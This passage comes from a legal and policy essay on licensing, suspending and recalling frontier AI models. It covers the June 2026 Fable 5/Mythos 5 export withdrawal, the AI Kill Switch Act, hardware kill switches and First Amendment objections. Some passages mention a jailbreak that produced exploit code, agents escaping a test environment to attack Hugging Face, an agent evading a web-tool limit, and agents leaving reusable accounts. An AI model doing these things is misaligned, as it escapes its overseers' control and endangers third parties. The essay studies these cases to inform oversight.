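A company that ignored a suspension would face a fine, and fines raise a constitutional problem that suspensions mostly avoid. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined an investment adviser and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court ruled that they had a right to a jury, mainly because the fine was meant to punish and deter. It also noted that the charge closely resembled common-law fraud. The Court recognizes an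 exception for "public rights", matters such as customs and immigration that the government could historically settle without a court. It also distinguished a 1977 decision that let an agency fine employers, because the workplace safety rules in that case did not come from the common law.

On this reasoning, a lab accused of lying about its test results would very probably get a jury. A lab accused of exceeding a technical limit looks more like the employers in the 1977 case, but appeals courts disagree about such cases. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2025) upheld a $1,900 fine the FAA imposed in-house for badly packed paint. The Fifth Circuit threw out a fine of about $19,000 for selling unauthorized vapes, according to Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Panel Says Vape Seller's Fine Violated 7th Amendment* (2026). Vapes need federal permission before sale, so that case is the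 closer parallel to releasing an unlicensed model. *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, on the blog Notice & Comment, describes a pending case about farm workers' visas in which the Supreme Court may settle how far the exception reaches.

Congress can avoid the dispute by copying the Federal Communications Commission's penalty process. The Congressional Research Service explains in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) that the commission may issue a penalty order without a jury because the company does not have to pay until the government wins a new jury trial. The penalty accrues no interest, and the commission may not use the order against the company in other proceedings. A licensing authority that followed this model could not revoke a license because of an unpaid fine and would have to prove the underlying conduct separately.

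An authority could probably suspend a license without a jury trial. A federal judge held in January that *Jarkesy* does not stop the SEC from barring people from the industry in its own proceedings (DLA Piper, *SEC industry bars post-Jarkesy*, 2026). The two advisers in that case have appealed (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). If the ruling survives, an authority could suspend a license after its own hearing and would need a jury only when it sought money.

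### Models on the developer's own servers

Most early work on AI safety rules focused on tests before release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) started the planning literature on recall by asking what a developer should do when those tests miss something. It lists five kinds of correction: blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing features, forbidding risky uses, and shutting the model down. A developer can also combine them, for example by removing an agent's ability to act on its own in hospitals and power plants but keeping it elsewhere. The paper recommends that developers decide in advance which events trigger each step and who has the authority to order it.

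All five are available when the model runs only on the developer's servers, because every request passes through them. Companies have acted quickly when they wanted to. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and it began restoring the earlier version three days later. That July, xAI's chatbot Grok posted praise of Hitler, and the company later said the faulty instructions had been live for 16 hours. These faults were embarrassing and easy to see, but a model that helped a few people attack computer networks might run for months before anyone noticed.

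The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the best-documented case of a government forcing a recall. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, three days after releasing the models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had shut them off by late that evening. It cut off every customer because it could not reliably identify foreign nationals in real time. Blocking some users, the mildest correction on O'Brien and colleagues' list, would have satisfied the order if the company had already built a tool to do it.

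According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. An administration official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

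Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Section 558(c) would not have helped Anthropic, because the export-control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from it.

On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively. Fable 5 had been offline for almost three weeks because of a flaw whose seriousness the two sides never agreed on.

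A statute could reduce such disputes by specifying how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a suspension or recall. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skilled work an attack still needs, and how easily others can find the technique. An authority could adopt these criteria, though somebody other than the developer should do the scoring. The comparison with existing tools also needs a fixed baseline. Otherwise each lab could justify its new model by comparing it with the last one, and the permitted danger would grow with every release.

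### Copies on other people's computers

Some customers use a model through a cloud company. Anthropic had to restore Fable 5 on the services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft separately from its own, which suggests that a recall order should bind cloud hosts as well as the developer. A recall is harder to enforce against a bank that runs a licensed copy in its own data center. The developer can send a corrected version or demand that the bank delete the old one, but either works only if the bank complies. A license could require the developer to keep a list of everyone who holds the weights and to include in each contract a duty to stop using them after a recall. Inspectors would still have to trust the bank's report that it had stopped or visit to check.

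An authority cannot recall published weights. It could order the developer and sites such as Hugging Face to stop distributing them, and could forbid licensed businesses to use them, but people who had already downloaded the files would keep them. When Google removed Gemma, a family of open-weight models, from its AI Studio website in the fall of 2025, copies that people had already downloaded kept working. Google removed it after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had fabricated criminal accusations against her.

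O'Brien and colleagues limit their plan to models whose developers control access, because they consider its restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models. But in one of their scenarios, an open model leads to the recall of a closed one. A company's model weights leak, and users of the leaked model devise attacks that get past the filters on a competitor's stronger model. The competitor cannot repair the filters fast enough, so it withdraws its model.

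Aguirre concludes that open-weight models should get no exemption from safety rules, and that regulators should assume people will remove any safeguard they can. A licensing authority can approve a hosted model on moderately good evidence because it can correct a mistake later. It loses the power to suspend a model once the weights are published, so it should require stronger evidence before approving their release.

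### Agents in the middle of a job

Suppose the lab switches off the purchasing agent's model at noon on a Friday. The agent has placed 12 of the day's 40 orders and promised one supplier a payment by five o'clock. It has also written a program that reorders milk every night. The program doesn't use the model, so it keeps running. The agent's passwords stay valid until the suppliers and the bank cancel them. If the startup's software switches automatically to another model, that model gets the passwords and the half-finished plan.

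Accounts can stay open after the agent that opened them is switched off. Switching off Mythos 5 during UK AISI's July tests, for example, would not have closed the accounts it had left for later agents to reuse.

A shutdown plan should be part of the license application. It would list the agent's passwords and who can cancel them, provide for freezing its payments, and name an employee to take over its unfinished tasks. The plan would also need both an immediate shutdown and a slower one. An agent that is breaking into computers should stop mid-task, while one that is ordering too many groceries can finish or cancel its current order first.

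The longer a model has been on sale, the harder it is to recall, because more businesses have built on it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few people depended on Tay or Galactica when they were withdrawn. Fable 5 had been out for only three days when it was withdrawn. When OpenAI dropped GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, after more than a year, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. If hospitals and power companies relied on a model, suddenly shutting it down could itself kill people.

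The paper suggests arranging substitutes in advance and letting approved customers in critical industries keep their access. That exception is risky during an attack because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. In the scenario with the leaked model, the company considers keeping its trusted customers connected but decides against it for this reason. A tested substitute is safer, even if it is an older model or a team of people working by telephone.

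### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House on July 23, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as co-sponsor. It would apply to systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, if the company selling access earned at least $500 million from them the year before. These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users, or suspend particular accounts. The secretary of homeland security would also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model down or returning customers to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", a term from the 2023 paper.

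After a "covered incident", the secretary could order any proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, and tell users how the order affects them. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no end date for an order and no standard for lifting one.

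Covered incidents include resisting a shutdown, hiding an action from monitors, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. They also include any case where a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. This could cover an agent that gets around a limit on its web tool, as Claude did with link-shortening services. But the list includes almost no misuse by people, so the bill would not have authorized the June order against Fable 5.

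The bill might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face either. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) notes that the sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that attack. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was still testing the agents. The red-teaming exemption arguably didn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so that exemption might still have applied. The bill also covers only technology that a company offers to outsiders. Congress could close both gaps by including unreleased models and ending the exemption once a system gets out of its test environment.

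The penalties are open to a different challenge because the department itself could impose them after a hearing but without a jury. It could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. The vape seller won its case, which was over $19,000, because it had not had a jury. The bill also lets the attorney general sue, and a court order to shut down would be more useful in an emergency than a fine that the company could contest for years. Lieu said on August 6 that the bill had to pass this year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), but Congress had not passed it by early December.

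### Chips that need permission to keep running

A shutdown order works only if somebody carries it out, so Aguirre proposes building the power to stop a model into the chips that run it. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and have permission for a fixed amount of computing, after which it would need a new signed message from a "governor", which might be the chip's manufacturer or a public agency. The governor would turn a model off by no longer sending these messages. Aguirre notes that phone makers already lock stolen phones remotely with similar hardware.

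The length of each permission determines how fast a recall works. If permissions last an hour, a recalled model stops within an hour, but a two-hour failure of the governor's computers would stop every model that depends on them. If permissions last a week, models would keep running through that failure, but a dangerous agent could run for up to seven more days.

The same signal would give officials a way to punish a company they disliked. Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from several governors. If a chip needed three signatures out of five, it would keep running unless three governors refused to sign, so one hostile governor could not stop it. Requiring all five would let any one of them shut the model down.

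This design could apply to a bank's private copy of a model, and even to published weights, but only on chips that implement it. Aguirre would require regular permission for clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, roughly a thousand of the Nvidia chips that were common in early 2025. Many open-weight models run on a single server, so the rule might stop someone from running many agents in one large data center, but not from running one agent at home.

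The chip would also need to identify the model it was running. Otherwise, withholding permission would stop everything on the cluster, including a hospital's scheduling software. The hardware could check a digital fingerprint of the weights, but changing a single weight would change an ordinary fingerprint. The signal is therefore most useful for shutting down a whole data center whose owner has defied an order.

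### The Boeing 737 MAX and Cruise

Regulators have suspended complex automated products before, including the Boeing 737 MAX and the driverless taxis that Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran in San Francisco. The 737 MAX's flight-control software could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and it contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. On October 2, 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

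| | Boeing 737 MAX | Cruise | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A second crash, with evidence linking it to the first | An injury, and a finding that the company had misrepresented safety information | A report of a jailbreak |
| Time to the order | 135 days after the first crash, 3 after the second | 22 days | At most 3 days after release |
| Legal act | An emergency order against flying, which left the type certificate in place | Suspension of the two driverless permits, but not the permit for testing with a safety driver | A new requirement for an export license |
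| Duration | 20 months | Never lifted | 18 days |
| What ended it | New software, wiring changes and pilot training | General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024 | A new filter and promises to the government |

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA could legally have grounded the plane, but it told pilots how to respond to the fault and let them keep flying. That December, its own analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash and Europe the day after that, while the FAA waited until March 13. A statute can give an AI authority the same power, but it should also set a level of estimated risk at which officials must either suspend a license or explain in writing why they have not.

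California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted faster partly because it stopped trusting Cruise. The department said that Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the car dragged the woman, and that it didn't get the rest until October 13. Cruise disputed this. A later review by the company's lawyers found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor connection but had not mentioned the dragging. The department suspended Cruise 11 days after getting the full footage. AI regulators will depend even more on what developers tell them, so withholding evidence should be a ground for suspension by itself. It would also often meet the willfulness exception in section 558(c).

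Suspension and recall were also separate in the Cruise case. California suspended the permits in October, and in November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars under federal vehicle-safety rules. California did not reinstate the permits when Cruise corrected the software, because the state also had to decide whether to trust the company.

The 737 MAX was still valuable after 20 months on the ground, but an AI model suspended for that long would not be, because at METR's current estimate the time horizon of the best models would have doubled more than five times. A long suspension would therefore amount to revocation without the hearing that revocation requires. On the day it suspends a license, the authority should state what evidence the company must provide to have it restored, and it should decide within a few weeks of receiving that evidence. If the authority later added a new demand,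 the company could show a judge the original list.

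## The free speech objection

Dario Amodei used the phrase "prior restraint" approvingly in 2023, but an opponent of licensing could use it in court as an objection. The opponent would argue that a model, or its output, is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that a licensing requirement is a prior restraint because it forbids release until an official approves. Courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional, so a court that accepted this argument would strike down the requirement unless the government met a very demanding test.

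The conclusion depends on every step. If the model isn't speech, the argument fails. If the license restricts speech only as a side effect, the government has a much easier test to meet. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech. Lawyers therefore argue from cases about encryption programs, newspapers, films and rallies in parks.

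### Whether a model is speech

The closest precedents on code come from the 1990s, when export rules required a license to publish encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish the source code (the human-readable version) of an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the code was speech because cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the license requirement was therefore an unconstitutional prior restraint. The ruling did not extend to object code, the version that a machine runs. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

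In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges must consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

On this basis, Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that train a model, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. They think courts will probably not protect the weights, because these are instructions to a machine and nobody can read them as an argument. That seems right for the weights as a file, but most critics of AI regulation care about the model's output.

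In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies remove and rank posts. It said that selecting and arranging other people's posts is expressive, like editing a newspaper's opinion page. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI developers, who choose the training data, set the goals of training and decide what a model should refuse to discuss. However, the Court did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online. In a concurring opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice at all when a language model is used to determine which posts are "hateful".

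In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had talked with one of the company's chatbots, Florida judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses the words "at this stage", which left her free to change her mind. She also let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech" in its defense, as the Free Speech Center reports. The order therefore gives regulators less support than its best-known sentence suggests. The free speech group FIRE wanted an appeals court to step in, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that early rulings on a new medium can become defaults for decades. The case later settled.

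Legal scholars disagree about whose rights are at stake. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, accept that an AI program has no rights and that its maker may not have foreseen what it would write. They rely mainly on the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The American reader had a right to receive the mail, whatever rights the foreign sender lacked. Volokh and colleagues say someone who reads a chatbot's answer is in the same position.

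Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, answers that a model's output is not its maker's speech, just as a child's remarks are not the parents' speech. Salib reads *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, and prefers *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) as the precedent. In *Mandel*, the Court let the government keep a Belgian Marxist out of the country because officials had a legitimate reason, even though American professors wanted to hear him. On Salib's view, readers' interest in AI output gets some protection, but a good safety rule can override it fairly easily.

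Volokh and colleagues have the stronger argument about chatbots. The *Lamont* opinion rests on the rights of the person receiving the mail, while *Kleindienst* was an immigration case, and courts defer to the government on immigration more than on almost anything else. But a right to listen requires a listener, and usually nobody reads the commands an agent sends to a server.

In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), which Mark and Scher cite, the sellers of a trading program objected to registering with federal regulators. The program told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and the sellers urged them to follow its instructions without second-guessing. The Second Circuit refused to treat those instructions as protected speech because they were meant to trigger an action without anyone thinking about them. Most of what an autonomous agent produces is more like those instructions than like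 an essay.

### When a license is a prior restraint

The modern rule against prior restraints comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state law let judges permanently shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper. The Supreme Court struck the law down, explaining that the main purpose of press freedom is to prevent restraints before publication. It left room for exceptions, such as bans on publishing troop movements in wartime.

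The exceptions are very narrow. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government met that standard in 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material. An AI licensing authority could almost never meet Stewart's standard, because it would be predicting what millions of users might do with a model.

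Mark and Scher argue that licensing belongs in a milder category, the administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if the procedure is fair enough. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore theater owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors, and Maryland admitted that they would have approved it. The Court threw out his conviction anyway, because an exhibitor who disagreed with the censors had to sue them and could wait months for an answer. It required three safeguards:

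- The censor carries the burden of proving that the film is unprotected.
- Within a short period fixed by law, the censor either issues the license or goes to court to stop the film.
- The court decides promptly.

These safeguards would require the authority to prove that a model is unsafe, rather than requiring the developer to prove that it is safe. The authority also could not keep a model off the market by missing its deadline. With all three safeguards, licensing would become close to a power to block releases.

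The rule for content-neutral permits is looser. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), campaigners for legal marijuana challenged an ordinance that required a permit for any park event with more than 50 people. The Court unanimously held that *Freedman* did not apply, because the park district was managing a shared space without regard to what anyone said there. Chicago only needed standards clear enough to guide its officials and let a judge review their decisions. Its ordinance listed 13 grounds for refusal and gave officials at most 28 days to decide.

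*FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licenses for adult businesses, offers a middle position. The lead opinion required a quick decision and prompt court review but allowed the city to leave it to the applicant to file suit. The reason given was that a business has every incentive to go to court when it cannot open without a license, and a lab with a finished model has the same incentive.

Which rule applies depends on what the license tests. A court could apply *Freedman* because an AI examiner reads what a model writes, much as a film censor watches a film. But if the examiner checks only whether the model breaks into computer systems, the license is more like Chicago's park permits, which regulated crowds.

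The June 2026 export letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have been hard to defend under either rule. It was issued under a later version of the regime that the *Bernstein* panel had rejected, partly because it lacked a firm time limit and meaningful court review. Congress has exempted export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Anthropic could have argued that officials had singled out one speaker without a published standard. The government's best answer would have been that the models' ability to find software flaws is a function rather than a message.

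### Which level of scrutiny applies

If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses. If the law has another aim and restricts speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny. The standard case is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which a protester burned his draft card and claimed that this was speech. The Court upheld his conviction because the government had a substantial interest in keeping draft records, that interest was unrelated to suppressing his opinion, and the law restricted expression no more than the interest required.

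Two rulings from 2025 make *O'Brien* more useful to a licensing authority. The first is *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' data. They also deferred to Congress's prediction of what China might do, and AI licensing would rest on predictions too. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and the case centered on control by a foreign adversary, so an American lab would have a stronger case than TikTok did.

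*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* concerned a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. The law plainly refers to content, but six justices applied intermediate scrutiny. They reasoned that minors have no right to see the material, so Texas could enforce that limit even if doing so incidentally burdened adults. The government could argue by analogy that nobody has a right to break into a computer, so a check on an agent's ability to do so burdens lawful users only incidentally. The analogy is imperfect because people also use the same ability to test their own networks, but it is much better than any argument the government had before 2025.

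Lower courts have since upheld other restrictions on online services. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's limits on minors' use of social media, a decision Masnick and Gellis criticize in *netchoice*, a page of posts on the blog Techdirt. In August a federal court in San Jose refused to block a California law on algorithmic feeds. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes the judge for protecting a company's decision to remove a post but not its decision to recommend one. If that distinction survives on appeal, it will weaken the claim that everything an algorithm selects is its owner's speech.

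Courts have so far issued few rulings on AI laws themselves. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to undress people in photographs. Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, despise the tools but call the ban wildly overbroad. In September a judge ruled against the company because it had waited almost three months to sue, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026). The ruling therefore gives little guidance on whether a state may ban an AI tool for what it can produce. A Montana case from the same month is more informative because it involved politics.

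### A hacking test and a persuasion test

Both of the following license conditions have serious supporters. Persuasion was one of Sam Altman's own examples in 2023. The numbers here are invented.

| | Autonomous cyberattack | Political persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | No license if the agent breaks into more than 1 in 100 practice networks that it has no permission to enter | No license if ten minutes with the model moves voters' opinions by more than 3 points on a 100-point scale |
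| What the examiner measures | Whether commands got into a computer | Whether people changed their minds |
| Could the government punish the harm itself? | Yes, when a person does it intentionally | No, unless it involves something like fraud or defamation |
| Does the condition depend on ideas? | No | Yes, since someone must decide which opinions are political |
| Likely scrutiny | Intermediate | Strict |

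The government could defend the hacking condition without mentioning any opinion. Salib compares such rules to the zoning law in *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), which restricted where adult theaters could open. The law referred to what the theaters showed, but the Court treated it as content-neutral because the city's stated aim was to prevent crime. The case for the hacking condition is stronger than Renton's because a break-in causes harm directly, while Renton had to rely on a theory about how films affect neighborhoods.

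The condition is safest if examiners watch what the agent does on a practice network. If they scored written answers about software flaws, they would be judging explanations like those security researchers publish every week, and a developer could cite *Bernstein*. Tests for biological weapons have this problem because they rely heavily on written answers. Mark and Scher accept that instructions for making a weapon are speech and that a ban on them might face strict scrutiny. They think such a ban could survive, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Court let Congress forbid Americans to train terrorist groups even in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that any attack was imminent.

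Political persuasion is a much worse subject for a license, because the harm the government wants to prevent is that people hear an argument and find it convincing. If a model moved voters five points toward a carbon tax by giving accurate figures and answering their objections well, it would fail the test. The lab could pass only by making the model explain the tax badly or refuse to discuss it, and either way voters would learn less about a policy they may have to vote on.

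A regulator might try to be fair by limiting only one-sided persuasion. If the model moved people five points toward the tax and two points against it, the lab would have to close the gap. But the Supreme Court said in *Moody* that a government may not force private speakers to change their mix of views to improve the balance of public debate. Supporters could reply that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has more influence than any newspaper. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court spent six pages describing a similar argument about the power of a few media owners, but still struck down a law that gave candidates a right of reply.

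*TikTok* doesn't help much either. The government also defended that law as protection against covert Chinese manipulation of what Americans see, but the Court avoided relying on this reason. Even Salib, who would give AI output the least protection, doubts that the government may skew what a model tells people to favor a political orthodoxy. Volokh and colleagues' example of a law the First Amendment must forbid is a ban on AI output that criticizes the government. Congress should leave out a rule that makes scholars with such different views uneasy.

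A condition aimed only at deception would be easier to defend, such as a test of whether a model will pose as an election official and give voters the wrong polling date. Volokh notes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) that AI output remains subject to established exceptions such as defamation. But the Montana case suggests that legislators would have to write the condition carefully. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Judge Susan Watters sided with a political action committee accused of breaking a state law on AI deepfakes in elections. The state lost even though faked video has a weaker claim to protection than an honest argument about taxes. *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (Manney, 2026), a conservative commentary, faults the state for making criticism part of the offense.

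### Drafting a license that could survive

Congress could lower the risk most by basing the license conditions on what a system does. The statute would list break-ins, self-copying and evasion of shutdown, and would bar the authority from considering the opinions a model expresses. It would also leave research papers and training methods alone, because they are the parts of AI development most like Bernstein's source code. A lab waiting for a license on an agent could still offer a version that only answers questions, if that version passed its own tests. This would help the statute under intermediate scrutiny, because users would still have another way to get the information.

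The reasons Congress gives in the statute's findings also matter. In *TikTok*, the concern about data was enough by itself to uphold the law. A licensing statute could rely on that precedent if its findings cited the risk of cyberattack. If they also cited misinformation, opponents could use them as evidence that Congress wanted to control speech.

Procedure is harder, because the procedure most likely to survive in court also makes for the weakest license. Congress could write a fallback into the statute. The developer would normally carry the burden of proof, but if a court held that a condition restricts speech because of its content, the burden for that condition would shift to the authority, which would have to approve the model or sue within perhaps 30 days. The normal rule would still apply to the hacking test even if a judge decided that the biology test needs *Freedman*'s safeguards.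 Under either rule, the statute should include published standards and a fast route to court.

Replacing the license with a duty to publish information would not end the litigation. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may also violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test.

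Critics say careful drafting only hides the problem. Barthold argues that a government could call a book a product, or a film a form of conduct, and regulate either out of existence. Barthold also says the duty of care for AI services in several bills amounts to "a duty to censor". This objection is strong against rules on what chatbots tell people but weak against a test of whether an agent breaks into computers. Barthold accepts that the state may regulate an AI company's data practices and cybersecurity.

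Mark and Scher concede that developers cannot train one behavior without risking changes to others. Training an agent to pass the hacking test may also make it refuse to teach a student how passwords work, much as Fable 5's new filter blocked harmless coding requests. Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court refused to hold a bookseller strictly liable for an obscene book because he would then stock only the books he had inspected. A lab afraid of losing its license would be similarly cautious. The authority could reduce this caution by measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests, but it would then be examining what the model is willing to discuss.

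No statute can fully prevent informal pressure. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if the White House vets models before release, it can extract concessions from labs whose revenue depends on its approval. Presidents care about models' output. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use only models that do not favor "ideological dogmas" such as diversity programs. Barthold thinks that order might be constitutional because it covers only models the government uses. An official reviewing a license could phone a lab and make the same request about a model meant for the public.

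The Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use their regulatory power to coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A lab could therefore sue if an official called and pressed it to change its model's answers. But it would have to prove what the official said, and it would be suing the agency that decides whether to license its next model. Most labs would probably change a few answers about politics instead, without their users ever finding out.

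## Limits on what Congress can hand to an agency

A licensing statute that respects free speech could still fail because of how Congress wrote the agency's powers. Opponents have two objections, which people often confuse. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give the agency enough guidance, and the major questions doctrine requires Congress to have clearly granted the agency the power in the first place.

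If Congress passed a one-line law telling the Commerce Department to license AI systems "as it sees fit", the department would clearly have the power but no guidance on how to use it, so the law would face a nondelegation challenge. If the department instead claimed to find a licensing power in a 1950 law with pages of criteria for rationing steel, the challenge would rest on the major questions doctrine, because Congress was not thinking of AI when it passed that law. Losing the major questions case would end the licensing program but leave the 1950 law in force, whereas losing the nondelegation case would invalidate the statute itself, and Congress would have to start again.

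### How much guidance is enough

The Constitution gives all federal lawmaking power to Congress. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has let Congress leave decisions to officials if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for them to follow. As the Court restated the test in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has followed them. Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decisions can affect the whole economy than when they settle a narrow question, such as the definition of a grain elevator.

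The Supreme Court upholds almost every statute challenged for handing over too much of Congress's power. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a Harvard Law Review essay, notes that the Court has struck down only two on this ground, both in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of certain oil without specifying when or why he should. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries. The Court has upheld instructions as loose as to regulate in the "public interest".

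Gorsuch (2019) argued for a stricter rule in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States*. Congress had required sex offenders to register, but let the attorney general decide whether and how the law applied to more than 500,000 people convicted before it passed. Successive attorneys general made different choices, and Herman Gundy faced another ten years in prison for breaking a rule that one of them had written. Five justices upheld the law, though one of them, Samuel Alito, was willing to reconsider the doctrine in a later case.

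Gorsuch would let Congress make the policy and leave officials to "fill up the details", such as the design of tax stamps for margarine. Congress could also make a rule depend on a fact that an official has to find, as when it authorized the Brooklyn Bridge on condition that the secretary of war found the bridge would not obstruct ships. Finally, Congress could give the president wide discretion over matters that already belong to the executive, including much of foreign affairs.

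Chief Justice Roberts joined that dissent, but in 2025 he joined the six-justice majority that kept the old test in *Consumers' Research*. The case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for schools, rural areas and the poor. Congress had told the FCC to collect "sufficient" money from phone companies, without stating a cap. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor, so the FCC must collect enough to fund the program but no more than it needs.

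The ruling also supports the use of fees and private evaluators in a licensing regime. Because the Court refused to require a numerical cap on charges, Congress could let an agency bill AI labs for the cost of its reviews without setting one. The Court also accepted the FCC's use of a private company to calculate the charges, because the commission could revise the company's figures and had the final say. In 1936, by contrast, the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers write rules for the rest. A private evaluator could therefore test a model and recommend a decision, but Congress should not let it refuse a license without review by an official.

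### A threshold that an official can move

The Sanders-Casar bill starts with a threshold of 10^25 operations, but its new secretary could reportedly redefine "advanced" AI as the technology changed. The sponsors' early summary does not define "advanced". If the statute gave no criterion either, a secretary could lower the threshold to 10^20 and cover a narrow tool such as AlphaFold. A developer could then face prison because an official had changed the threshold, which is uncomfortably close to Gundy's case.

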